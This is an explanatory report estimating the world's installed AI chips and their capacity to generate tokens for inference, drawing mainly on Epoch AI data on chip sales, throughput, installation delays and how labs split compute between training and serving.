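# Global Computing Capacity for AI Inference and the Limit It Sets on Machine Cognitive Output

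## The question, the calculation and the terms it uses

Inference capacity is the amount of text, code and reasoning that AI systems could produce at a given time with the chips that exist. Running a large model takes specialised chips that are expensive and in short supply, so the stock of chips limits machine output, roughly as the number of workers and the hours in their day limit human output.

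The question is how much output resembling thought the world's installed AI chips could produce if all of them ran models, and how that amount compares with what people produce. Nobody publishes a direct measurement of the chips' total output, so researchers start from chip sales and multiply through several steps to estimate how much text the chips could produce, and then how much finished work that text would yield. Most of the current figures come from one research group, Epoch AI, so a mistake there would carry over into many other estimates.

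### Chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions that make up most of an AI model's arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the main examples. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Developers use them for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and for inference, which runs the trained model to produce output.

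FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a chip does each second. The figure means little without the number format because, as a rough rule, halving the binary digits (bits) in each number doubles the operations a chip can do per second. AI models now commonly run on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

Inference needs fast memory as well as arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits beside the processor and holds the model and its working data. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 80 gigabytes of HBM for Nvidia's H100 and 180 for the newer B200. Large models don't fit on either chip. Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, has a trillion weights and takes up 500 gigabytes even in a 4-bit format, so just holding it would take seven H100s. Operators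 therefore link chips together, and many published figures describe a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (the GB200 NVL72 or the later GB300 NVL72) rather than a single chip.

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. "Dense" means that the rate excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

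Epoch AI itself calls this measure an imperfect proxy, and it can be a very poor one for inference. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. On the agent workloads in that index, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit operations, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). A million GB300s therefore count as 2.5 million H100-equivalents, but could replace about 25 million H100s on those workloads. The 25-fold figure is modelled and may be too high. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes a check on a newer model, Kimi K3, in which a GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. Even so, converting H100-equivalents into text at one fixed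 rate can easily produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of several.

### Tokens and agents

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts it at about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. The number of tokens in a given text varies between models, and the ratio of tokens to words varies between languages.

Input tokens are those the model receives, and output tokens are those it generates. Output includes reasoning tokens, which some models write while working out an answer and which are not part of the reply the user sees, so a two-line reply can use far more tokens than its length suggests. Capacity estimates usually count only output tokens, whereas companies that report their traffic often combine input and output. Inputs tend to be several times longer than outputs, so confusing the two kinds of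 count produces large errors.

An agent is a model session that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, written for Nvidia, Koparkar (2026) describes an agent that researches a company for an investor. It queries financial databases, searches news and filings, starts a second agent to compare the company with its peers, and then writes a recommendation. Tokens accumulate at each step and become input to the next, so the input grows as the task goes on. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, showing that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Nvidia sells chips for this purpose, but the growing input would push token use well above that of a chat in any case, though the multiple will depend on the task.

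### The calculation

Four numbers lead from chips to tokens, and two more lead from tokens to work:

> Tokens per second = chips × inference share × tokens per second per chip × fraction of time busy
>
> Tasks done = tokens ÷ tokens per task × success rate

The inference share is the fraction of installed computing power that serves models to users, as opposed to training, research or other uses. Here is an example with round numbers, chosen for illustration only. Take 1 million chips, half of them serving models, each producing 5,000 tokens per second while it works, and working 60% of the time:

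> 1,000,000 × 50% × 5,000 × 60% = 1.5 billion tokens per second

Suppose also, again for illustration, that each attempt at a task takes 1 million tokens and that the model succeeds half the time. Then 1.5 billion tokens are enough for 1,500 attempts and 750 finished tasks every second, or about 65 million finished tasks a day. Dividing this figure by the number of tasks one person finishes in a day gives the number of worker-equivalents, the usual unit for comparing machine output with human output.

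The round figure of 50% for inference has some support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for inference and the rest for research and training. But that estimate covers only one company, and much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Some of that power probably runs recommendation systems or generates sound and images, which is also inference but produces no text.

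The figure of 5,000 tokens per second per chip is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, or about 5,500 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports much lower measurements for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 255 output tokens per second from a B200 and 91 from AMD's MI355X. With 255 in place of 5,000, the example gives 77 million tokens per second instead of 1.5 billion. The two sources don't really conflict, because they cover different setups: DeepSeek's model is larger (1.6 trillion weights against 1 trillion), SemiAnalysis required 75 tokens per second for each user where Epoch AI required 35, and the B200s were not in a 72-chip rack. Some of the gap may also arise because Epoch AI fitted a formula to tests on smaller systems and then applied it to a full rack.

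The 60% utilization figure is a placeholder, and utilization is hard to interpret because a busy chip may be repeating earlier work. An agent returns to its earlier context at every step, and if the chip has dropped that context to make room for other users, it must compute it again, as WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) explains. WEKA, which sells data storage for AI systems, ran a test with the cloud company Nebius on eight B300 chips serving 512 coding sessions. According to Nexithon Technologies, when the chips had only their own HBM to rely on, 60% of the work of processing input (a stage called prefill) went on context that the system had already processed. Adding a shared storage layer multiplied the output tokens per chip-hour by 3.7. WEKA was testing its own remedy, so other systems may well gain less. Still, the rate per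 chip in the calculation must come from tests that include such repeated work. Otherwise the formula credits the chip with tokens that it didn't produce while repeating work.

Because the factors multiply, their errors do too. If each of the four numbers in the first line could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could in the worst case be 16 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a factor of about four is more typical. When the stock includes several types of chip, the sound method is to calculate the first line separately for each type and add the results.

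### In what sense capacity is a limit

The product of these factors is an upper limit only for a given model, workload and date. It depends more on the installed equipment and how it is used than on the laws of physics.

The number of tokens a rack produces per second depends heavily on the model it runs. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, lists 15,462 tokens per second for a 72-chip GB200 rack running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 486,141 for the same type of rack running DeepSeek R1 and 879,542 with OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B. The highest figure is 57 times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from the tests themselves, since each used its own set of inputs and the Llama test drew on long documents.

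Even with the same chips and model, output depends on the workload. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them, could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, given 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more like a long agent session, the estimate fell by a factor of 40, to 500 million.

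The date of a capacity figure matters because better software lets the same chips do more. Nvidia doubled its throughput through software alone, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. New versions of the programs that serve models can appear days apart, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceMAX Open Source Inference* describes a benchmark that reruns its tests every night for this reason. A capacity figure from a year ago is therefore probably too low for what the chips that existed then can do now.

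The world's total token output doesn't measure quality. A token of nonsense counts the same as a token of a correct proof, and the easiest way to raise the total would be to run a small, weak model on every chip. Only the second line of the calculation accounts for quality, through the success rate and the number of tokens per task. A better model may write fewer tokens per second yet finish more tasks, because it fails less often or needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

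### Peak capacity, usable capacity and actual output

People use "capacity" for different quantities, and one can be many times larger than another. Peak capacity is what the chips would produce if they all ran at their maximum rate, with no losses in software or communication and no limit on how long users wait. Epoch AI estimated a theoretical 640,000 tokens per second for the GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, then adjusted for inefficiencies seen in real tests to get the 400,000 used in the example above.

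Usable capacity is the most that the chips can produce while still answering users fast enough. It is lower than peak capacity partly because of a trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed at which each user receives tokens. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off in detail. When a system serves many requests at once, they share the work of reading the model's weights from memory. Total output rises and each token gets cheaper, but every user waits longer.

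Results published in November 2026 by MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, indicate the size of the effect. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's successor to the GB300 rack, delivered 48,929 tokens per second while serving 1,536 requests at once. Each user got about 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, the same class of system delivered 804 tokens per second in total, but each user got 161, and nine in ten received their first token within a fifth of a second. Epoch AI assumes that usable output requires at least 35 tokens per second for each user, which the run with 1,536 requests narrowly missed.

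Engineers use the term goodput for the number of requests per second that finish within every time limit the operator has set. As a system takes on more requests, its total throughput can keep rising while its goodput falls, because more of the answers arrive late. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark applies the same idea to agents. According to NVIDIA, it replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at once without dropping below set speeds.

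The gap between usable capacity and the peak depends on how much delay the work can tolerate. A person in a chat window will not wait through nine seconds of silence, but an agent's overnight work can tolerate that delay. An operator with many such agents could run the chips much closer to their limit, though each agent would take longer to finish.

Actual output is what the chips produce after accounting for idle hours and low demand. In the illustrative example, the half of the chips that serve models have a usable capacity of 2.5 billion tokens per second. They run 60% of the time, so their actual output is 1.5 billion. If the owners switched all the chips used for training and research to inference, usable capacity would double to 5 billion. At 9,000 tokens per second per chip, close to Epoch AI's theoretical rate, the peak for all one million chips would be 9 billion.

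Figures for actual output are scarce and hard to compare with estimates of capacity. Epoch AI calculated a capacity of 20 billion tokens per second for short requests. Google has said that it serves 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms, but that number very likely includes input tokens. Assuming eight input tokens for every output token, Epoch AI estimated Google's output at about 130 million tokens per second, many of which probably came from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6.

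## Counting the AI chips installed worldwide

The calculation starts with the number of chips, but no chip designer regularly publishes how many it has sold. Epoch AI estimates these sales in its AI Chip Sales dataset, mostly from what the sellers earned.

### Nvidia

Nvidia sells the most AI chips and discloses the most about them. Every quarter it reports the revenue of its data center business, split into "Compute" (chips and servers) and "Networking" (cables and switches). Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, up from $38.9 billion the year before. Epoch's analysts treat 95% to 99% of Compute revenue as hardware sales and allocate it among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors about each product. They then divide each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

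For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the three months to January 2025, and Epoch's price range for the B200 has its middle at about $37,000:

> $11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

Two of those three months are in 2024, so about 198,000 of the chips fall in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales lists 201,198 for that quarter.

The price per chip is the weakest input to the estimate. Analysts put a 72-chip GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. But Nvidia books part of that money as Networking revenue, and other companies assemble some of the racks and keep a share. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Nvidia's Compute business receives $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, a range it admits is somewhat arbitrary. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimated chip count is about 9% too low.

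Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided the only direct check on Epoch's model. He said that through October 2025, excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure amounts to 3 million GPUs. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

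The Hopper result is a weaker test of the model than the Blackwell result, because the analysts already knew Huang's number when they chose their Hopper prices. Huang had put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch attributed $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would have meant 5 million chips at $25,000 each, so the analysts assumed higher prices. The model's Blackwell count is 15% too low. Its Blackwell prices may be a little too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper variants than the model assumes. Adding the missing Blackwells and removing the surplus Hoppers would raise the world total for that date by about 5%, a small error for a number inferred from company accounts.

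### Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. Nobody publishes the price per TPU, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and power parts and then allows for Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. With a 60% gross margin, the price is:

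> $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

Epoch's median price estimate is $12,000 per chip. If the margin were 50%, the low end of Epoch's range, the price would be $10,000 and the same spending would buy 25% more chips. The split between TPU generations is also uncertain because it relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. This affects the chip count because a TPUv7 costs about three times as much as the older v6e.

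AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and its ordinary server processors as a single figure. The company said AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. For later quarters, analysts estimate the AI chips' share. Their estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is 40% to 53% of the combined revenue of $4.34 billion.

In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but the next month Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A separate model, which extrapolated from satellite images of two large Amazon campuses, gave 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch now uses Amazon's figure. For the original estimate, its analysts had neither revenue figures nor a unit count to work from, and their error inflated the January world total by about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

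Drawing on other analysts' figures, Epoch estimates about 600,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips and 200,000 of its 910B chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000 Ascends, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch's dataset now also includes Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's processing power.

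### Omissions and error ranges

The dataset leaves out the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, Intel's Gaudi, and the products of startups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI thinks these chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this partly on the supply of memory and packaging for AI chips, and concedes that its research into the individual companies was mostly shallow. The dataset also leaves out gaming GPUs and, as of February 2026, didn't include Amazon's new Trainium3.

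The error ranges come from Monte Carlo simulation. A program repeatedly picks a random value from the plausible range of each input, such as the price or the split between models, and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the range that holds the middle 90% of results is the confidence interval. According to Epoch AI, the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. Some intervals are much narrower than others. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 541,000 B300s, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000, and 51,000 TPUv7s, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000.

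Such an interval can be no more reliable than the ranges used to calculate it. The analysts call their own Huawei intervals "relatively unprincipled". The January Trainium2 count, which turned out to be 1.8 times too high, had no interval.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, Nvidia's older A100 does 624 trillion, and a B200 in a 72-chip rack does about 5,000 trillion:

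> A100: 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.32 H100-equivalents
>
> B200: 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53 H100-equivalents

One B200 therefore counts as eight A100s. The A100 supports only integers at 8-bit precision, while newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers. The conversion treats the two formats as equal.

A single number per chip leaves out differences in memory, number formats and actual performance. The H200 counts as one H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80. The B300 counts the same as the B200, although it has about 100 gigabytes more. The count also ignores that some chips can calculate in 4-bit numbers at roughly twice the speed. And because the rates come from specification sheets, a Huawei chip is counted at its full rated value regardless of how well it runs real models. Li's Inference Performance Index is an attempt to correct some of these problems.

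At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million AI chips, with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two totals match by coincidence, because millions of less powerful chips, such as Google's TPU v5e at 0.2 H100-equivalents each, offset the Blackwells at 2.5 each.

### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the first total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That total came out on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and included Nvidia's sales only through October 2025. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total for the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million.

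For later dates, the growth rate is the best guide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in a November 2026 summary that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September, the total sold rose from about 16 million H100-equivalents in September 2025 to about 42 million. Extending the recent sales trend from the end of 2025 gives about 39 million. So 40 million is a reasonable but rough figure for autumn 2026.

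The first three totals below are sums of the quarterly medians in Epoch AI's January 2026 table, and the last is the rough estimate just described.

| Date | Sold since 2022, in millions of H100-equivalents | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.3 | |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | about 3× |
| Autumn 2026 | about 40 | about 2.6× |

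The early growth rates are somewhat too high, because the count omits chips sold before 2022 and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024.

In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubled every seven months. In October 2026 it reported that newly added capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI fitted both rates to quarterly sales, even though the first describes the total stock. This works when sales grow at a steady rate for a long time, because the stock then grows at the same rate.

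Sales grew unevenly. They rose nearly six-fold in a year, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. A trend line includes this surge if it starts in 2022 but not if it starts in 2024.

The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, when sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents added to the 7 million already sold. Its growth has since slowed to about the rate at which sales are growing. Projections depend heavily on the growth rate assumed, since over two years the stock grows 11-fold at 3.3 times a year but 6-fold at 2.5 times a year.

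Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds the signs of this statistically insignificant and suggests that the market may just be between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's purchases have not slowed. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was double the quarter before and about 2.5 times a year earlier.

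### The stock measured in memory bandwidth

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each new token, so memory bandwidth, the speed of that reading, often limits output more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI has also measured the stock of chips by bandwidth, multiplying each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. The total is about 70 million terabytes per second and is growing 4.1-fold a year. At that speed, the world's chips could together read the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 about 140 million times a second.

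Separating the H100 from the H200, which has faster memory, was the hard part because Nvidia reports their sales together. The analysts assumed that the H200's share rose along an S-shaped curve and fitted the curve to six pieces of evidence. One was a US export rule that capped H200 sales to China at half of the chip's cumulative US sales. Press reports put the cap at up to 1 million chips, which implied about 2 million H200s in all.

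The published range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second reflects only uncertainty about which variant of each chip customers bought. The number of chips is much less certain, so the range makes the total look more precise than it is.

Bandwidth has apparently grown 4.1-fold a year, and 8-bit arithmetic 3.3-fold. If so, a count in H100-equivalents understates how quickly the capacity to generate text has grown.

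### From chips sold to chips running

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be in use yet. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The full delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker receives the chip, well before it reaches a data center. Epoch AI therefore considers delays of one and two quarters. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

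The delay matters so much because sales are growing so fast that the newest chips always make up much of the total. With a three-month delay, about 32 million of the 40 million chips sold by autumn 2026 would be running.

Epoch AI notes that chips can also sit in warehouses if the grid can't supply enough power, but it doesn't estimate how many do.

Failures and retirements reduce the total by less. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of Nvidia's chips had been lost to failure, or 27% in the worst case. The data behind that estimate seem to account for chips going out of service. They show the total computing power of the Volta generation, launched in 2017, falling by about a quarter between 2022 and the end of 2023, and a running total of sales could not fall.

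The AI Chip Sales totals don't subtract chips that have been retired or have failed. Retirements hardly matter, because all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the stock at the end of 2025. Scrapping all of them would reduce the total by less than a one-quarter installation delay does. Failures are a bigger concern because they also affect new chips, and a loss near 27% would matter as much as the delay.

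### Checks from buildings, power and customs

Epoch AI's data center research starts from buildings instead of sales. Its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then use the images, building permits and company statements to estimate each site's power capacity and computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

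A later count by Epoch AI covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The five with the most computing power hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents on 4.4 gigawatts. At the same ratio, all 99 would hold about 17 million, but the true figure is likely lower because many sites probably have older chips that do less computing per watt.

This is good evidence that a large part of the chips in the sales data exist and have a building to run in. It can't confirm the world total, because the 44% is a share of a world total that presumably comes from the same sales data.

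Power capacity provides only a loose check on the chip count. The chips in the January 2026 total would draw over 10 gigawatts at their rated maximum, and a whole data center needs about twice as much power as its chips, so the total implies over 20 gigawatts of capacity. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that all AI data centers had a capacity of "roughly tens of gigawatts" in late 2025, but a chip count twice as large would be too. Measured electricity use would also be hard to convert into a chip count, because the data centers that Epoch AI tracks typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

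Customs records are the most independent of the three sources, because governments collect them for other purposes. They are most useful for China, where the sales data are weakest. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, counting imports since 2022 and chips made there. Chinese companies' share in the ownership data was just over 5% at the end of 2025.

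Smuggling could explain most of the gap, since the ownership data exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly brings China's share to nearly 10% of the stock at that date.

Customs records also show signs of the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since two countries' trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons, but one this large is hard to explain as a bookkeeping difference.

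All these checks come from one organisation, Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) also used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters in a note on AI infrastructure. The note treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of those to Google's own TPUs. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

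Owning chips is different from using them. As Epoch AI points out, most leading AI developers rent theirs, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The United States has received 72% of the computing power sold since 2022, according to the customs-based estimate. Texas has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The largest site by computing power is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has roughly 100,000.

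Chinese companies can legally rent chips in other countries, subject to some restrictions. The ownership figures count those chips under their foreign owners, and the customs figures count them under the country where they are installed, so neither measures how much computing power Chinese companies can use. China's share of use is therefore probably higher than its share of the chips.

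## How much of the installed compute serves models

The share of chips that serve models is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. Companies report chip sales in their accounts, but owners don't have to report what their chips do, and they can switch them between training and serving. Most of the evidence is financial and comes from leaked budgets and the prospectuses of AI companies going public. Those documents sort spending by its effect on profit, and their categories only roughly match the split between serving users and everything else.

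### What else the chips do

Training is the best-known use of compute other than serving models, but the run that produces a released model takes only a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. They took each company's total research spending from investor documents or press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations they required. The rest of the money went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and chips sitting idle between jobs.

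Some of this research is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The chips generate tokens for every attempt, just as they do for a customer, but no user sees them. Developers also use their own models as assistants, and Anthropic's accounts classify that use as research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An agent that writes code for Anthropic's engineers does the same kind of work as one that a customer pays for, so a share based only on customer use leaves out some machine output.

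Recommendation and advertising systems take a large part of the compute at Meta and probably at Google. The systems that choose posts and ads on Meta's platforms are now large transformers, the type of network behind language models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites analysts who guessed in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its "core business", but this is consistent with a much lower share. If 70% of the spending was for AI and 51% was for the core business, the core business could have included all the non-AI spending. Recommenders would then have taken as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending.

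Image and video models seem to account for a smaller share, at least at OpenAI. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI's video app Sora 2 generated about 330 million videos in 2025 at a cost of roughly $250 million, about 3% of the company's inference spending. Speech, biology and robotics models use chips too, and operators keep some chips in reserve for busy hours.

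### What each lab uses

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute available to five leading American labs for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column divides each median by the 16 million H100-equivalents that would have been running then if installation took one quarter.

| Lab | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
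|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling as the company grew. With servers and other equipment included, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, and a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts for 2.5 times the processing power. After small corrections, the calculation is:

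> 1,950 megawatts × about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.74 million

Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is reassuring. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives a figure about a third higher than the other method does.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The estimate of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but press reports put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a later Wall Street Journal report of $7.3 billion, taken from a draft of the prospectus, which narrows the gap only slightly.

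SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis that the company has described in detail. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall:

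> 3.42 million running × 46% ≈ 1.58 million

SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training. If that figure and the 46% estimate of DeepMind's total share were both right, DeepMind would have only 6% of Google's compute left to run Gemini, which seems too little for a model that answers queries in Google Search. For Meta, the analysts assume that the lab gets about half of the company's chips, with a range of 33% to 80%, an estimate they call "vibe-sy".

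OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 22% of the running stock assuming a three-month installation delay and 30% assuming a six-month delay, in line with the 20% to 30% that Epoch AI reports. All five labs together had 38% with the shorter delay. The other 62% includes the rest of Google's and Meta's chips, smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own compute.

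These shares can change without any new chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated the inference share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press accounts of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that meant two years and doubled the research figure, which brings research and training to $5 billion and the inference share to 26%. Without the doubling, the inference share would be 31%. The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast.

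By contrast, Willison (2024) quotes a claim that OpenAI rented the equivalent of 350,000 A100 chips from Microsoft and used about 290,000 of them, over 80%, to run ChatGPT. But 350,000 A100s equal only about 110,000 H100s, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 and less than a third of what it had a year later. The rented chips were probably only the part of OpenAI's compute meant mainly for serving.

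By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between serving models and developing them. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports of more than $8 billion for inference, with $4.5 billion for paying users and most of the rest for free ones. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for research and training. OpenAI's later accounts suggest a slightly lower inference share. TechSpot reports $7.5 billion in cost of revenue, which is the cost of serving paying customers, and $10.6 billion in research payments to Microsoft. If all of that money went to compute, inference made up 41% of the total. The true share could well be higher, because OpenAI seems to book the cost of serving free users under marketing.

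The newest figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, which lists $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving free users cost at most another $640 million. The table adds figures that Epoch AI compiled for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025.

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
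|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8–9 billion | over $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4–3.0 billion | 27–34% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
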